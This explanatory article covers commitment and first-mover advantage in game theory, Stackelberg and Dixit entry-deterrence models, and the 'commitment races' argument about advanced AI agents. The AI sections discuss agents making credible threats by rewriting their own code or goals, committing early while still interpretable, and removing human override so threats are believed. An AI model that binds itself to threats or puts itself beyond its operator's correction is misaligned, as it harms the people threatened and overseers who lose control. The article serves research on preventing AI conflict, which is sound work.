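# First-mover commitment advantages and escalation risk among AI agents

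## Commitment, credibility and the advantage of moving first

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. In game theory, a commitment is a step an agent takes to change what others do by removing its own later options or making them worse for itself. Examples include an army burning the bridge behind it and a firm building a factory it could never resell. The agent that commits first is called the leader, and the one that sees the commitment before choosing is called the follower. The leader has a first-mover advantage when it earns more than it would if both sides chose at once. Much of the idea developed in the 1950s, in work on wage bargaining, tariffs and nuclear deterrence, and economists later used it to explain how large firms compete. It now interests people who study AI agents (AI systems that act on someone's behalf), because agents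 that all understand the advantage might rush to commit before the others do.

### How losing an option can strengthen a bargainer

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Schelling (1956) began with a puzzle about haggling over a house. The house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, the seller would accept less than $16,000, and each knows the other's position. Any price between those figures leaves both better off than no sale, so neither can hold out for a particular price by pointing to the facts. Each knows that the other would give way rather than lose the deal.

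Schelling's buyer gets out of this by making an enforceable bet with a third person that he will pay no more than $16,000. If he pays more, he forfeits $5,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 for a house worth $20,000 to him, so he would walk away. The seller, who has seen the bet, can take $16,000 or keep the house. Schelling wrote that in bargaining "freedom may be freedom to capitulate", and the buyer gets a better price here by giving up the option of paying more.

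The bet changes what the buyer would want to do, so it is not a bluff. But it works only if it is binding, the seller sees it in time, and the seller can still adjust.

Making a commitment binding is harder than it looks. Schelling pointed out that the seller could offer the person holding the bet a modest sum to release the buyer, threatening otherwise to sell at $16,000, in which case the holder collects nothing. If everyone involved in a contract can negotiate, the contract may only change whom they bargain with and over what. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, lists the broader ways to make a commitment credible. A party can reduce its own freedom of action (the burnt bridge), change its own future payoffs (the bet), or manipulate risk, for instance by letting a dispute grow dangerous enough that neither side fully controls it.

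Schelling imagined a society in which the words "cross my heart" are absolutely binding. When two parties negotiate a sale face to face, the first to make a firm offer wins. If they bargain by letter and the oath takes effect at signature, one party may sign while the other's signed letter is still in the post. There is then no sale, because they have committed themselves to incompatible prices. A party known to be unreachable by mail has an advantage, because the other side's letter cannot deter it from making its own commitment.

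Schelling borrowed the doctrine of the "last clear chance" from accident law. Two parties heading for a collision may lose the power to prevent it at different moments, and the one who keeps it longest has to decide. A commitment leaves that last chance to the other side. If the other side can no longer prevent the collision, the commitment only makes the damage certain. Schelling (1980) makes the same point in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, when he warns against picturing commitment as a foot race that the first player across the line wins by rule. The second player still chooses the outcome, and the first mover has only shaped which outcome that player will prefer.

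### Why an unbacked threat fails

An agent's best response is the plan that serves it best, given the other agents' plans. A Nash equilibrium is a set of plans, one for each agent, in which every plan is a best response to the rest, so no agent gains by changing its plan alone. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) explains that the concept matters because if all the agents expected some other outcome, at least one of them would do better by departing from it, making the expectation false.

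Nash's test, however, can accept a threat that the threatener would rather not carry out. A three-step game adapted from one in *The Strategy of Conflict* illustrates this. A threatener first announces that it will punish a refusal. The target then complies or refuses. If the target refuses, the threatener either punishes it or lets the refusal pass. The target gets 1 for complying, 2 for refusing unpunished and 0 for refusing and being punished. The threatener gets 2 if the target complies, 1 if it lets a refusal pass and 0 if it punishes, since punishing hurts both.

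"Comply" and "punish any refusal" form a Nash equilibrium, because the target prefers the 1 it gets by complying to the 0 it gets if punished, and the threatener loses nothing by planning a punishment it never has to carry out. Working backwards from the last step gives a different result. Once the target has refused, the threatener gets 0 from punishing and 1 from letting the refusal pass, so it doesn't punish. The target can foresee this, so it refuses and gets 2 instead of 1, just as it would without the announcement.

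The economist Reinhard Selten closed the gap with a stricter definition of equilibrium. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, each player's plan must be a best response from every point in the game onward, including points that the players never expect to reach. "Punish any refusal" fails this test at the third step, so the compliant outcome is not a subgame perfect equilibrium. Myerson traces this work back to Schelling. Selten himself remarked that Schelling had raised the question of how people bind themselves to threats and promises, and that the game theory popular at the time had assumed the question away.

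Suppose instead that the threatener first arranges to pay a fine whenever it lets a refusal pass. With a fine of 3, letting the refusal pass yields 1 - 3 = -2, and punishing yields 0. Punishing is now the best response, so the target complies, and the threatener neither pays the fine nor punishes. A fine of 0.5 would be too small to make the threat credible, because the threatener would still get more from backing down (0.5) than from punishing (0). Schelling uses other numbers to make the same point, that a penalty below the critical size is pure loss and a sensible player does not take it on.

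A threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the target, as Schelling and Slantchev both argue. In the game above, the punishment lowers the target's payoff by 2 and the threatener's by 1, compared with an unpunished refusal. The threatener's loss could be 50 without changing the target's reasoning, provided the fine grew to match. But if the target misread the situation and refused anyway, the threatener would have to carry out the punishment and lose 50 instead of 1.

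Repeated dealings can sometimes supply credibility without any fine. Myerson considers two players who meet twice. In the first meeting, each would gain 20 by turning aggressive while the other stays friendly. If the second meeting is the same game, a promise to reward friendliness is not credible, because aggression is each player's best choice in the last round whatever happened earlier. But if the second meeting is a different game with two equilibria, a good one worth 50 to each player and a bad one worth 20, the players can expect the good one after friendly conduct and the bad one after aggression. A player who turned aggressive would then gain 20 in the first meeting and lose 30 in the second, so both stay friendly. The threat is credible because playing the bad equilibrium is each player's best response when the other plays it.

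### Chicken

Two drivers head straight for each other, and the first to swerve loses face. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda on preventing conflict between advanced AI systems, gives the game these payoffs, with driver A's first in each pair:

| | B swerves | B drives on |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 0, 0 | -1, 1 |
| A drives on | 1, -1 | -10, -10 |

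If B swerves, A's best response is to drive on (1 against 0). If B drives on, A's best response is to swerve (-1 against -10). So there are two equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other drives on, and each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves. In a third equilibrium, both choose at random, each driving on one time in ten, so there is some chance of a crash. The drivers cannot tell from the payoffs alone which equilibrium to expect.

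Collins gives the standard remedy in *Strategic moves and commitment*. Driver A rips out the steering wheel and throws it out of the window. A can no longer swerve, which removes the top row of the table and, with it, the equilibrium that A disliked. B must now choose between -1 and -10, so B swerves and A gets 1.

Shouting "I will not swerve" does not commit A in the same way. If B drives on anyway, A still prefers swerving (-1) to crashing (-10), and B knows it. A side bet would commit A only if the penalty for swerving exceeded 9, the difference between those two payoffs. A worse crash would require a larger penalty, which is one reason stories about Chicken feature discarded steering wheels rather than wagers. Throwing out the wheel helps A only if B sees it happen and still has a wheel to steer with.

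### A market worked through

Chicken has two actions. Firms usually choose from a whole range, and there the gain from moving first depends on how far the rival retreats. Suppose two firms sell the same product, production costs nothing, and the price is 120 minus the total output of both. A firm that makes *q* units while its rival makes *r* earns

*q* × (120 − *q* − *r*).

For a given *r*, this is largest when *q* = 60 − *r*/2, which is the firm's best response. The firm cuts its output by half a unit for each extra unit the rival produces.

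If the firms choose at the same time, each must produce its best response to the other's output. This holds only when each produces 40, since 60 − 40/2 = 40. Total output is 80, the price is 40 and each firm earns 1,600. Economists call this the Cournot model, after Augustin Cournot.

In Heinrich von Stackelberg's model, one firm instead chooses its output first, and the other sees that choice before choosing its own. The leader knows that the follower will respond to an output of *q* by producing 60 − *q*/2. The price will therefore be 120 − *q* − (60 − *q*/2) = 60 − *q*/2, and the leader's profit will be *q* × (60 − *q*/2). The leader maximizes this profit by producing 60. The follower then produces 30, the price falls to 30, and the leader earns 1,800 while the follower earns 900.

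| Outputs | Price | Profits |
|---|---|---|
| 40 and 40, chosen together | 40 | 1,600 and 1,600 |
| 60 by the leader, 30 by the follower | 30 | 1,800 and 900 |
| 60 by the leader, 40 by a follower that will not retreat | 20 | 1,200 and 800 |
| 60 and 60 | 0 | 0 and 0 |

The leader gains 200 over the simultaneous game and the follower loses 700. Together they earn less than before, and their customers pay less.

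The leader has an advantage only if it cannot change its output later. Once the follower has settled on 30, the leader's best response is 45, which would bring in 45 × 45 = 2,025, so a leader free to revise its output would want to cut back from 60. A follower that foresaw the cut would make more than 30, the leader would have to take that into account, and both would end up back at 40. An announced plan to make 60 is therefore as empty as the unbacked threat in the three-step game. A factory already running at 60, with no way to slow it, makes the commitment credible.

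The table also shows why a follower might wish it could refuse to reduce its output. By holding at 40 against a leader's 60, it would give up only 100 of its own profit and cost the leader 600. Once the leader has fixed its output, the follower gains nothing from that sacrifice, so a follower playing its best response does not make it. If the follower could have visibly committed to 40 before the leader chose, the leader's best response would have been 40.

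In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, a monograph translating between game theory and machine learning, Garrido-Merchán (2026) reports that in any two-player game, a leader that can commit to a random mixture of actions, as well as to a single one, does at least as well as in any equilibrium of the simultaneous game. In one of the monograph's examples, the leader has two actions, and the first always gives it a payoff exactly 1 higher than the second. If both sides move together, the leader takes the first action, the follower responds to it, and the leader gets 2. If the first action is removed, the follower switches to a reply that suits the leader, which then gets 3. Committing to an even coin toss between the two actions would give the leader 3.5, if the follower, which is then indifferent, makes the reply the leader prefers.

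The result holds only if the follower can observe the leader's policy. Otherwise, Garrido-Merchán adds, the leader is not really a leader. The leader must also be able to commit to a mixed strategy. A player who has to commit to a single visible move in rock-paper-scissors will lose, and in such games the second mover has the advantage.

### Race, escalation and clash

Writers on commitment often run together three kinds of trouble that have different causes.

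In a commitment race, each side tries to commit before the other. In the market above, a firm earns 1,800 if it leads and 900 if it follows, so a firm that expects its rival to lead would give up as much as 900 to get in first. It might build before it knows how large the market is or has a good design. Clifton describes the same incentive in Chicken, where each driver has reason to throw out the steering wheel as soon as possible, and worries about it among AI systems. A race can still end without a collision if one side commits first and the other sees this and backs down, in which case they lose only what they gave up by acting in haste.

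In escalation, each side answers the other's hostile or binding move with one that raises the stakes. Two drivers who both accelerate toward each other are escalating, since a crash would now be worse, but both can still swerve. A party may choose to escalate because it has no way to commit firmly. Schelling observed that a donor's threat to end all foreign aid is hard to believe when ending it would hurt both sides, while a threat to make a small cut for each small misuse of funds is easy to believe, and a few early cuts make the threat of later ones more credible.

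A clash occurs when two parties make incompatible commitments that they can't reverse, as when both firms fix their output at 60 or both drivers throw out their steering wheels. Schelling's crossed letters show that a clash requires neither haste nor rising stakes, since two patient people can write to each other in the same week. The second party only has to bind itself before it learns that the first has done so.

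A race to commit first becomes dangerous when news of a commitment takes time to arrive. Hurrying shortens the time between the two commitments but not the delay in the news, so the second party is more likely to commit without knowing that the first already has. If news arrives immediately and each side checks for it before committing, even a very fast race should leave one leader and one follower.

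A clash of commitments is not always final. Schelling noted that once a threat has failed, both sides want to undo the commitment behind it, but different ways of undoing it favour different sides, and they may not succeed. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2024) builds on Schelling's essay with a formal model in which a party can back down but incurs a penalty for doing so. Compatible demands lead to immediate agreement, while incompatible ones lead to delay and then to concessions that carry this penalty. Schelling also counted the fear of committing at the same moment as a rival among the things that deter parties from committing at all.

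## Why AI agents might race to commit

In the examples so far, the order of moves was mostly fixed in advance. When it is open, each agent has a reason to commit before the others do. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argued that this reason may be strong enough to make advanced AI systems commit before they understand what they are committing to. His essay is short and informal, and he described its claims as "weakly held", but later researchers on conflict between AI systems, including Clifton, have taken up the problem from it.

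### The argument, premise by premise

Kokotajlo starts with agents that choose their actions entirely by the expected consequences. He calls them consequentialists, in a narrower sense than the philosophical one, because they do not care how their options came about. If a rival has used a threat to spoil every option but one, such an agent takes the remaining option regardless of the rival's malice. Kokotajlo calls these agents "cowards" because they give in to credible threats, as the follower did when it retreated in the earlier market, and "bullies" because they threaten anyone they expect to give in without retaliating.

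Many people are not like this. Clifton cites the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. People typically refuse very unequal splits, even though refusing costs them money. AI systems that learn from people, or that train alongside other agents, might learn to do the same. The premise therefore describes one kind of agent developers might build, and the rest of the argument weakens as other kinds become more common.

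Among agents that bully others or give in to bullying, whoever commits first can largely dictate what the others do. A likely victim can also protect itself by committing never to give in, but only if the bully learns of this before making its own commitment. So even an agent with no wish to threaten anyone has a reason to commit quickly.

An agent also has a reason to wait, because it could use the time to learn about the world and its rivals. Kokotajlo grants this but thinks the wish to be first will lead agents to commit well before the best moment. He compares the situation to the centipede game, in which two players alternate, each choosing either to take the larger share of a growing pot or to pass. Both gain if they keep passing, but each would like to take the larger share just before the other does.

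The earlier market, where a leader earned 1,800 and a follower 900, can show how strong the pull is. Suppose a firm can be sure of leading if it fixes its output today. A month of study would raise a leader's profit to 2,000, but the rival may commit during that month, with probability *p*, and leave the firm with 900. Waiting is better only if

(1 − *p*) × 2,000 + *p* × 900 > 1,800,

which means that *p* must be below 2/11, or about 18%. If the study were worth 1,000 instead of 200, the firm could tolerate a risk of up to about 53%. The rival faces a similar choice, so each firm's patience depends on how patient it thinks the other is. Two firms that trust each other to wait may both wait, and a modest suspicion can set both off. Kokotajlo gives no estimate of how much AI agents would gain from further thought, or of how much they would lose by coming second. Without those figures his argument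 shows which way the pressure runs but not how hard it pushes.

Kokotajlo's last premise is that some hasty commitments will be disastrous. Two AI systems might each resolve early on, as a defense, to punish bullies severely, but define bullying slightly differently. When they meet years later, each has to punish the other. He thinks the stakes justify far more work on preventing such disasters, though he does not think they are the default outcome.

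### What "first" means

Kokotajlo adds that "first" refers to the order in which each agent learns about the others, not to clock time. An agent gives way to the commitments it has learned about by the time it chooses. As with Schelling's crossed letters, an earlier commitment does not influence a rival that commits before hearing of it. An agent can also influence a rival before acting, if the rival can predict what it will do.

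Prediction matters more for software than for people, since one program may be able to read another's code or run a copy of it. An agent that works out what its rival will do puts itself in the follower's position, so it may prefer to commit while it still knows little, or refuse to examine the rival at all. Agents then race to commit after less thought, regardless of who commits earlier in time. Kokotajlo expects the pressure to be worst in what he calls acausal bargaining, where agents never communicate and each reasons about what the other would do. In that setting an agent's thinking is visible to the other, so it cannot bluff.

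### Updatelessness

On most accounts of rational choice, an agent should pick the best action given everything it now knows. An updateless agent instead follows the plan it would have chosen before it learned some fact, even if the fact makes the plan look bad.

Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, illustrate this with a game of Chicken in which the other driver moves first and Alice sees that move before choosing her own. The other driver can perfectly predict how Alice would respond to each move. As in the earlier game, Alice gets −1 if only she swerves and −10 if they crash, but here she gets 0 if only the other driver swerves. If Alice updates, she will swerve once she sees the other driver driving on, so the other driver, foreseeing this, drives on. If Alice is updateless, she decides beforehand to drive on regardless of what she sees, and the other driver,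 foreseeing this, swerves. Alice's plan then comes first in Kokotajlo's sense, even though the other driver acts earlier.

Throwing out a steering wheel commits a driver in only one encounter, whereas adopting updatelessness commits an agent to do whatever seems best given its present beliefs in every later situation the rule covers, including situations it has never imagined. That is why Kokotajlo likens it to making a bunch of commitments all at once. The advantage of being early is larger than with a single commitment, but ignorance can also do more damage. Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless when he first learned of the idea, and later wrote that he was glad he could not actually commit to it.

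Whether being updateless protects an agent from this problem depends on the beliefs it held when it stopped updating. Some people expect highly capable agents to be updateless and therefore to escape the problem, since nobody gains by threatening an agent that will not respond. But if two updateless agents each started out believing that the other would probably yield, neither will yield.

Macé and colleagues examine a related weakness: an agent may bind itself before it has thought of some possibility. Suppose there is a probability *p* that the other driver is "crazy" and will drive on whatever Alice does. Always driving on then gives Alice −10*p* on average, while a policy of swerving whenever the other drives on gives her −1. She should commit to driving on only if *p* is below 1/10. If Alice has never thought of crazy drivers, she in effect sets *p* to zero, commits to driving on, and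 crashes when she meets one.

Macé and colleagues propose that Alice be "open-minded". When a new possibility occurs to her, she asks what probability she should have given it at the start, and switches to the plan that would then have been best. If her answer is 1/2, driving on gives −5 and swerving gives −1, so she swerves. But an ordinary driver who predicts this can drive on to make her think of crazy drivers, and she then swerves for someone who would otherwise have swerved for her. Macé and colleagues show that no rule can always be best by the agent's revised beliefs and also always be safe from this kind of manipulation. They prefer a rule that is best by those beliefs, even though rivals can sometimes exploit it. They also note that an open-minded agent might want to stop revising its plan permanently, for instance because rivals find a fixed plan easier to simulate. Such an agent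 again has a reason to commit early.

### How software could bind itself

The argument holds only if agents can make binding commitments. Kokotajlo thought this would be easy for AI, which could "just alter the code". But an AI agent usually has an operator who can edit it, retrain it or switch it off, so a rival has to consider what both the agent and the operator will do.

An agent might rewrite its own program, or build a successor, so that it will carry out a threat or will value doing so. A rival that can inspect the result has reason to believe the threat. Clifton therefore expects credibility to depend on how well others can interpret the agent, and asks whether agents that are becoming harder to interpret would hurry to commit while others can still understand them. Even readable code may not make a threat credible. In one of his examples, two robots play a game by pressing buttons.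 Each can read the other's program but cannot verify that the program controls the other's finger. Whoever changed the code or the goals may also be able to change them back.

Delegation to a fixed program avoids some of this, because a simple program is easier to check than a whole agent. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) expect people to delegate to AI agents as well, giving them instructions with complicated conditions to carry out. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, known as Dead Hand, is an older example of delegated retaliation, meant to guarantee a nuclear launch even if an attack had incapacitated the country's leaders. Hammond and colleagues observe that such a commitment may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to remove humans from the decision.

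Giving a human the power to override an automated system doesn't guarantee safety. In 2003 an automated American missile defence system shot down a British aircraft and killed both people aboard. The operators had one minute to override the system but trusted it. So an override can make a threat less believable without reliably preventing the harm.

Self-executing contracts are programs that hold a deposit and pay it out according to fixed conditions, ideally on a computer network that neither party controls. Unlike the person holding the bet in Schelling's house sale, a program with no discretion cannot accept a payment to release the buyer. But it needs reliable information about whether the buyer broke the condition, and anyone who can amend the program can still release the buyer. A second contract that refunds the penalty would also defeat the first.

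An agent can also commit by locking up resources, either by posting a bond or by buying something it cannot resell. The rival then has to verify only the deposit and the rule for losing it, not the agent's inner workings. The loss must be large enough and must matter to whoever makes the decision, so a bond is weak evidence of commitment if a wealthy operator will quietly reimburse the agent.

An agent can also become more believable without any device, by repeatedly doing what it said it would do. But a reputation has to attach to something that lasts, and Hammond and colleagues point out that deployers can create and destroy AI agents easily and from a distance. They suggest giving each agent a unique identifier so that others can look up its record. Even then, an operator could replace the model behind the identifier.

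While an operator keeps control, none of these devices is at once easy to use, visible and irrevocable. This makes a race among agents acting alone less likely, but Clifton notes that human overseers might also want to make commitments as early as possible. An operator can do so by giving up its power to intervene.

### A power that serves both promises and threats

Hammond and colleagues explain that preventing AI agents from committing to anything would rule out useful commitments as well as dangerous ones. An AI system could commit to erasing private information after using it, which no person or organisation can reliably do, so people could trust it with information they would otherwise withhold. An inability to commit can also lead to conflict. Hammond and colleagues cite the hypothesis that Germany's fear of Russia's growing power helped cause the First World War. If Russia had been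 able to promise credibly not to expand, Germany might have had an alternative to fighting.

But they call the ability "dual-use", because an agent that can make its promises credible can often do the same for its threats. Ransomware works better if victims believe that paying will restore their data. AI-controlled weapons could enforce complicated demands that a human force would struggle to monitor. A commitment can also be a mistake, such as automatic retaliation after a false alarm, and in a network of agents one triggered commitment could set off others.

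Human law already treats commitments to cooperate differently from commitments to threats. Courts enforce a contract of sale, but, as Clifton notes, the law doesn't typically let someone who makes a threat ask to be jailed for failing to carry it out. Hammond and colleagues look for similar ways to favour the cooperative uses. They would keep humans involved in the most dangerous decisions, develop agents that can renegotiate when circumstances change, and build trust through rules on identity and liability. They see some hope in reputation, because a reputation for carrying out threats is harder to earn than one for honesty. The threatener has to accept the losses from carrying out its threats and then escape punishment for them. They accept that nobody will entirely separate the good uses from the bad.

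### Objections and replies

Threats and costly fights are fairly rare in human society, so perhaps they would be rare among AI systems too. Kokotajlo replies that people are poor at binding themselves. A person cannot take on a lifelong vendetta at will, but software might be able to. Some AI systems might also be harder to retaliate against, and people do make brutal threats, especially where no authority governs them. The argument about binding depends on how well the devices just described work, and an agent whose operator can stop it can bind itself little better than a person can. The argument about authority is stronger, since it suggests that peace among people depends a good deal on institutions that AI agents may lack.

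A second objection is that any agent clever enough to be dangerous would foresee the disaster. Kokotajlo answers that the incentive to commit affects agents before they become wise, and that an early commitment may still bind them afterwards. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 forum post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), disputes this. It argues that there is no real time pressure, because an agent can deliberate for as long as it likes, provided it does not look at its rival's commitment or become too complex for the rival to simulate.

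Four days later the writer reported a potentially fatal flaw. Suppose an agent resolves to stand firm, except that it will yield to any rival that committed itself to an ultimatum before it could have known about this exception. An agent might make the exception because it seems to avoid fights with such rivals without encouraging more of them, since they were not counting on it. But if agents adopt it, blind and early ultimatums become advantageous again.

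A commenter on the post proposed a different defence: refusing unfair demands even at a cost to oneself. Suppose two agents are dividing $10 and one demands $6. If the other accepts with a probability just under 5/6, the demand yields slightly less than $5 on average, which is worse than asking for half. This deters a rival that knows about the policy when it chooses its demand, but not one that had already committed to $6 because it expected the other agent to give in. The outcome depends on how much agents know about each other's policies when they commit, and becoming smarter afterwards does not supply that knowledge.

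Concern for reputation might also keep agents from bullying others or giving in to bullies. Kokotajlo agrees that it usually does when the stakes are low. Even a coward won't hand over its lunch money if that would invite more bullying tomorrow. He doubts that this holds when a single threat could be devastating, or for agents that don't expect to meet others who would exploit their weakness. He also cites the folk theorem from game theory, which says that players who meet repeatedly and care enough about the future can sustain a very wide range of outcomes, including both fair arrangements and lopsided ones in which one side always gets its way. A bully that establishes its terms early may therefore keep them.

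### Questions that markets can help to answer

No one has observed powerful AI agents racing to commit themselves, but firms have long been in comparable positions. A firm mainly pursues profit, and it can commit itself by sinking money into a plant that its rivals can see. It cannot rewrite its own goals as software might, and courts and regulators restrain it, but its behaviour is still relevant to several steps of Kokotajlo's argument.

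The argument that AI agents might race to commit depends partly on the claim that a follower gives way. Economists can work out in which markets a rival retreats from an aggressive move and in which it fights back. Where rivals fight back, a leader may gain nothing from aggression. Economists can also check whether established firms build factories or cut prices before they need to, to keep newcomers out, and whether the newcomers stay away. If the gain from moving first is usually small, an agent has little reason to give up time for thought to get it.

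Economists can also study timing. When firms can choose when to commit, some may rush in while others wait to learn from a rival's mistakes. Economists can examine how much a commitment still influences a rival that can't see it clearly or suspects it can be undone. An AI agent's rivals have reason for that suspicion if its operator can still edit it. Economists can also study how often two firms each build for a market that has room for only one, and what happens to them afterwards.

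## Building capacity to keep rivals out

In the earlier market, the leader's output of 60 was believable because its factory could not slow down. Most factories can, so a firm with a large plant still chooses how much of it to run, and a newcomer deciding whether to enter cares more about that choice than about the plant's size. Economists spent much of the late 1970s and 1980s working out when building a large plant still commits a firm to high output. In their models, the firm already in the market is the incumbent and the possible newcomer is the entrant. Entry deterrence is anything the incumbent does to make entry unprofitable.

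A plant can commit its owner because its cost is sunk, meaning the owner cannot get the money back. Before building, a firm must earn enough on each extra unit to pay for both building and running the plant. Afterward, each extra unit only has to cover the running cost. Building early therefore changes what the firm will want to do later, much as the side bet did for Schelling's house buyer.

### Spence's idle factory

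Spence (1977), in *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing*, argued that incumbents deter entry by holding enough capacity to make a newcomer unprofitable, and that they need not use all of it while nobody enters. The spare capacity is a threat to raise output if a rival enters, pushing the price below what the entrant needs. Until then, the incumbent can restrict output, so customers pay more than they would if it kept rivals out by charging a low price. The idle plant also raises production costs.

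Idle capacity deters entry if the entrant expects the incumbent to produce at full capacity after entry. Dixit (1980), in *The Role of Investment in Entry Deterrence*, considered an entrant that instead expects the incumbent to do whatever is most profitable at that point. The entrant's sales push the price down, and the incumbent's best response is ordinarily to produce less than before. Capacity that was not worth using when the incumbent had the market to itself is even less worth using once a rival is selling too, so an entrant that works this out can ignore it. The threat to produce at full capacity then fails for the same reason as the unbacked threat in the three-step game, and Spence's outcome is not a subgame perfect equilibrium.

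### Dixit's model, step by step

Dixit's game has three stages. The incumbent first buys capacity, which it can later increase but not reduce. The entrant sees this capacity and decides whether to enter, paying a fixed cost if it does. In the last stage, the incumbent produces as a monopolist if the entrant stayed out. Otherwise, both firms choose how much to produce at the same time, as in the Cournot model.

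The incumbent's head start lowers its costs in the last stage. It pays only the running cost for each unit up to the capacity it has already installed, but beyond that it must also pay for new capacity. The entrant has installed nothing, so it pays both costs on every unit. The incumbent is therefore more willing to produce up to its installed capacity than beyond it.

Suppose the price is 120 minus total output, capacity costs 30 a unit, using it is free, and the entrant's fixed cost is *F*. We can work backward, as in the three-step game. If the entrant enters and produces *x*, an incumbent with spare capacity does best by producing 60 − *x*/2, the same response as in the earlier market, where production cost nothing. An incumbent that must buy capacity for each extra unit does best by producing 45 − *x*/2. The entrant always has to buy capacity, so its best response to an incumbent's output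 of *q* is 45 − *q*/2.

If the incumbent had built no capacity in advance, each firm would produce 30, since 45 − 30/2 = 30. If it had built more than it could ever want, it would produce 50 and the entrant 20, since 60 − 20/2 = 50 and 45 − 50/2 = 20. Building ahead can thus raise the incumbent's output after entry from 30 to at most 50. With a capacity *k* between 30 and 50, the incumbent produces exactly *k*, because it would reduce its profit by leaving capacity it has already built unused or by paying 30 for another unit.

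The entrant responds to *k* by producing 45 − *k*/2. The price is then 75 − *k*/2, which leaves the entrant 45 − *k*/2 on each unit after paying for capacity. Its profit is

(45 − *k*/2)² − *F*.

An incumbent facing no threat of entry would build and use 45 units, sell them at 75 each and earn 2,025. When entry is possible, its choice depends on *F*, as the table shows. An entrant that would only break even is assumed to stay out.

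| Entrant's fixed cost | Incumbent's capacity | Does the entrant come in? | Incumbent's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 506.25 or more | 45 | No | 2,025 |
| 441 | 48 | No | 2,016 |
| 400 | 50 | No | 2,000 |
| Below 400 | 45 | Yes | 1,012.50 |

When *F* is at least 506.25, the capacity a monopolist would choose anyway keeps the entrant out, because (45 − 45/2)² = 506.25. Economists call this blockaded entry.

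When *F* is between 400 and 506.25, the incumbent has to overbuild to keep the entrant out. If *F* is 441, the incumbent needs a capacity of 48, because the entrant would then expect to earn at most 21 on each of 21 units, which is no more than *F*. The incumbent uses all 48 units even though nobody enters, because the capacity is already paid for and a monopolist with no running costs would produce up to 60. The price falls from 75 to 72, and the incumbent's profit falls by only 9.

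When *F* is below 400, the incumbent cannot deter entry, because the entrant would earn 400 − *F* even if the incumbent produced 50, the most it would actually produce after entry. The incumbent therefore accepts entry and chooses the capacity that maximizes its profit in a shared market. That profit is *k* × (45 − *k*/2), which is largest at *k* = 45. With straight-line demand this is also the monopolist's capacity, but the entrant adds 22.5 units and the price drops to 52.50. The incumbent still gains from moving first, since it earns 1,012.50 rather than the 900 it would have earned if both firms had bought their capacity at the same time.

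Dixit also allows for markets where the incumbent could keep the entrant out but would earn more by letting it in. That doesn't happen here, because even with the most expensive credible deterrence, the incumbent earns about twice what it would by sharing the market.

### The price of a bluff

Now suppose that *F* is 100 and the entrant believes, as in Spence's model, that the incumbent will run whatever it has built. A capacity of 70 would keep the entrant out, because if it entered it would expect to earn (45 − 35)² = 100, just enough to cover *F*. With the entrant out, the incumbent would run 60 of its 70 units and leave 10 idle. It would take in 3,600 and pay 2,100 for capacity, for a profit of 1,500, compared with the 1,012.50 it could earn by sharing the market.

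An entrant that reasons like the one in Dixit's model would enter. The incumbent would then run 50 units and the entrant 20, at a price of 50. The entrant would earn 400 − 100 = 300. The incumbent would take in 2,500 and keep 400 after paying for its capacity. It would have done better by building 45 units and expecting entry.

The last 20 units of capacity achieve nothing because their owner would not run them if a rival entered. A commitment deters rivals only to the extent that its owner would later choose to carry it out, however much it cost to make. The same applies to an AI agent that buys equipment or computing power to deter a rival.

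A result about factories may not carry over to other conflicts. In *Deterrence in Oligopolistic Competition*, a paper for a workshop on preventing nuclear war, Wilson (1987) doubted that positive findings about markets hold in politics, but thought markets useful for refuting general claims about deterrence. Dixit's model is a counterexample to one such claim, that visibly spending more on a threat always makes it stronger. The claim fails in the model even though both firms are fully rational and know each other's costs, which are about the most favourable conditions for it.

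### An entrant can commit too

In Dixit's main model, only the incumbent can sink money before the firms choose their outputs. According to *Demand Growth and Strategically Useful Idle Capacity* (Robles, 2000), the economist Roger Ware changed the model in 1984 to let the entrant buy its capacity before that stage too.

This makes deterrence harder. Suppose the incumbent has 48 units and the entrant's fixed cost is 441. If the entrant responds with 21 units, it only breaks even and has no reason to enter. But if it builds 30, the incumbent's best response is to produce 45 and leave 3 of its units unused. The price would then be 45, and the entrant would earn 15 per unit, or 450 in total. That is 9 more than its fixed cost, so it enters.

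The largest capacity that can deter entry is now about 47.6 instead of 50, and the incumbent can keep out only an entrant whose fixed cost is at least 450. Dixit found a similar limit when he let the entrant set its output first after entry, and in this example that limit is also 47.6.

A large entrant may even drive the incumbent out. In *Capacity, Entry, and Forward Induction*, Ramey adds fixed costs that a firm can avoid by shutting down. By building enough capacity, the entrant can then signal that it intends to take the whole market, and the incumbent does better to leave. To prevent this, the incumbent typically has to build less at the start than it otherwise would. The higher the avoidable costs, the more it has to hold back and the smaller its advantage from moving first.

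### When idle capacity can pay

Dixit's conclusion that a rational incumbent never holds idle capacity depends on his assumptions about demand and timing. Later theorists found several situations in which holding idle capacity to keep rivals out would be rational. Studies of real industries disagree about whether firms do this.

Unusual demand is one condition under which idle capacity can deter entry. *Holding idle capacity to deter entry* (Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, 1985) gives an example in which the incumbent wants to produce more after entry, so capacity it left idle as a monopolist becomes worth running. As an extreme case, suppose customers spend a total of 3,600 on a product whatever its price. A monopolist collects the whole 3,600 however little it sells, so if running the plant costs anything, it keeps most of the plant idle. If an entrant then sells 20 units, the incumbent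 gets half the money, or 1,800, by selling 20 units, and two thirds, or 2,400, by selling 40. The incumbent therefore has a reason to start up its idle machines, and the entrant can see this in advance.

The incumbent's output here is a strategic complement to its rival's, meaning that the incumbent produces more when its rival does. Allen, Deneckere and colleagues (1994) point out in *Capacity Precommitment as a Barrier to Entry* that this cannot happen when the demand curve is a straight line or bends outward. This reaction can therefore make Spence's threat credible only in some markets.

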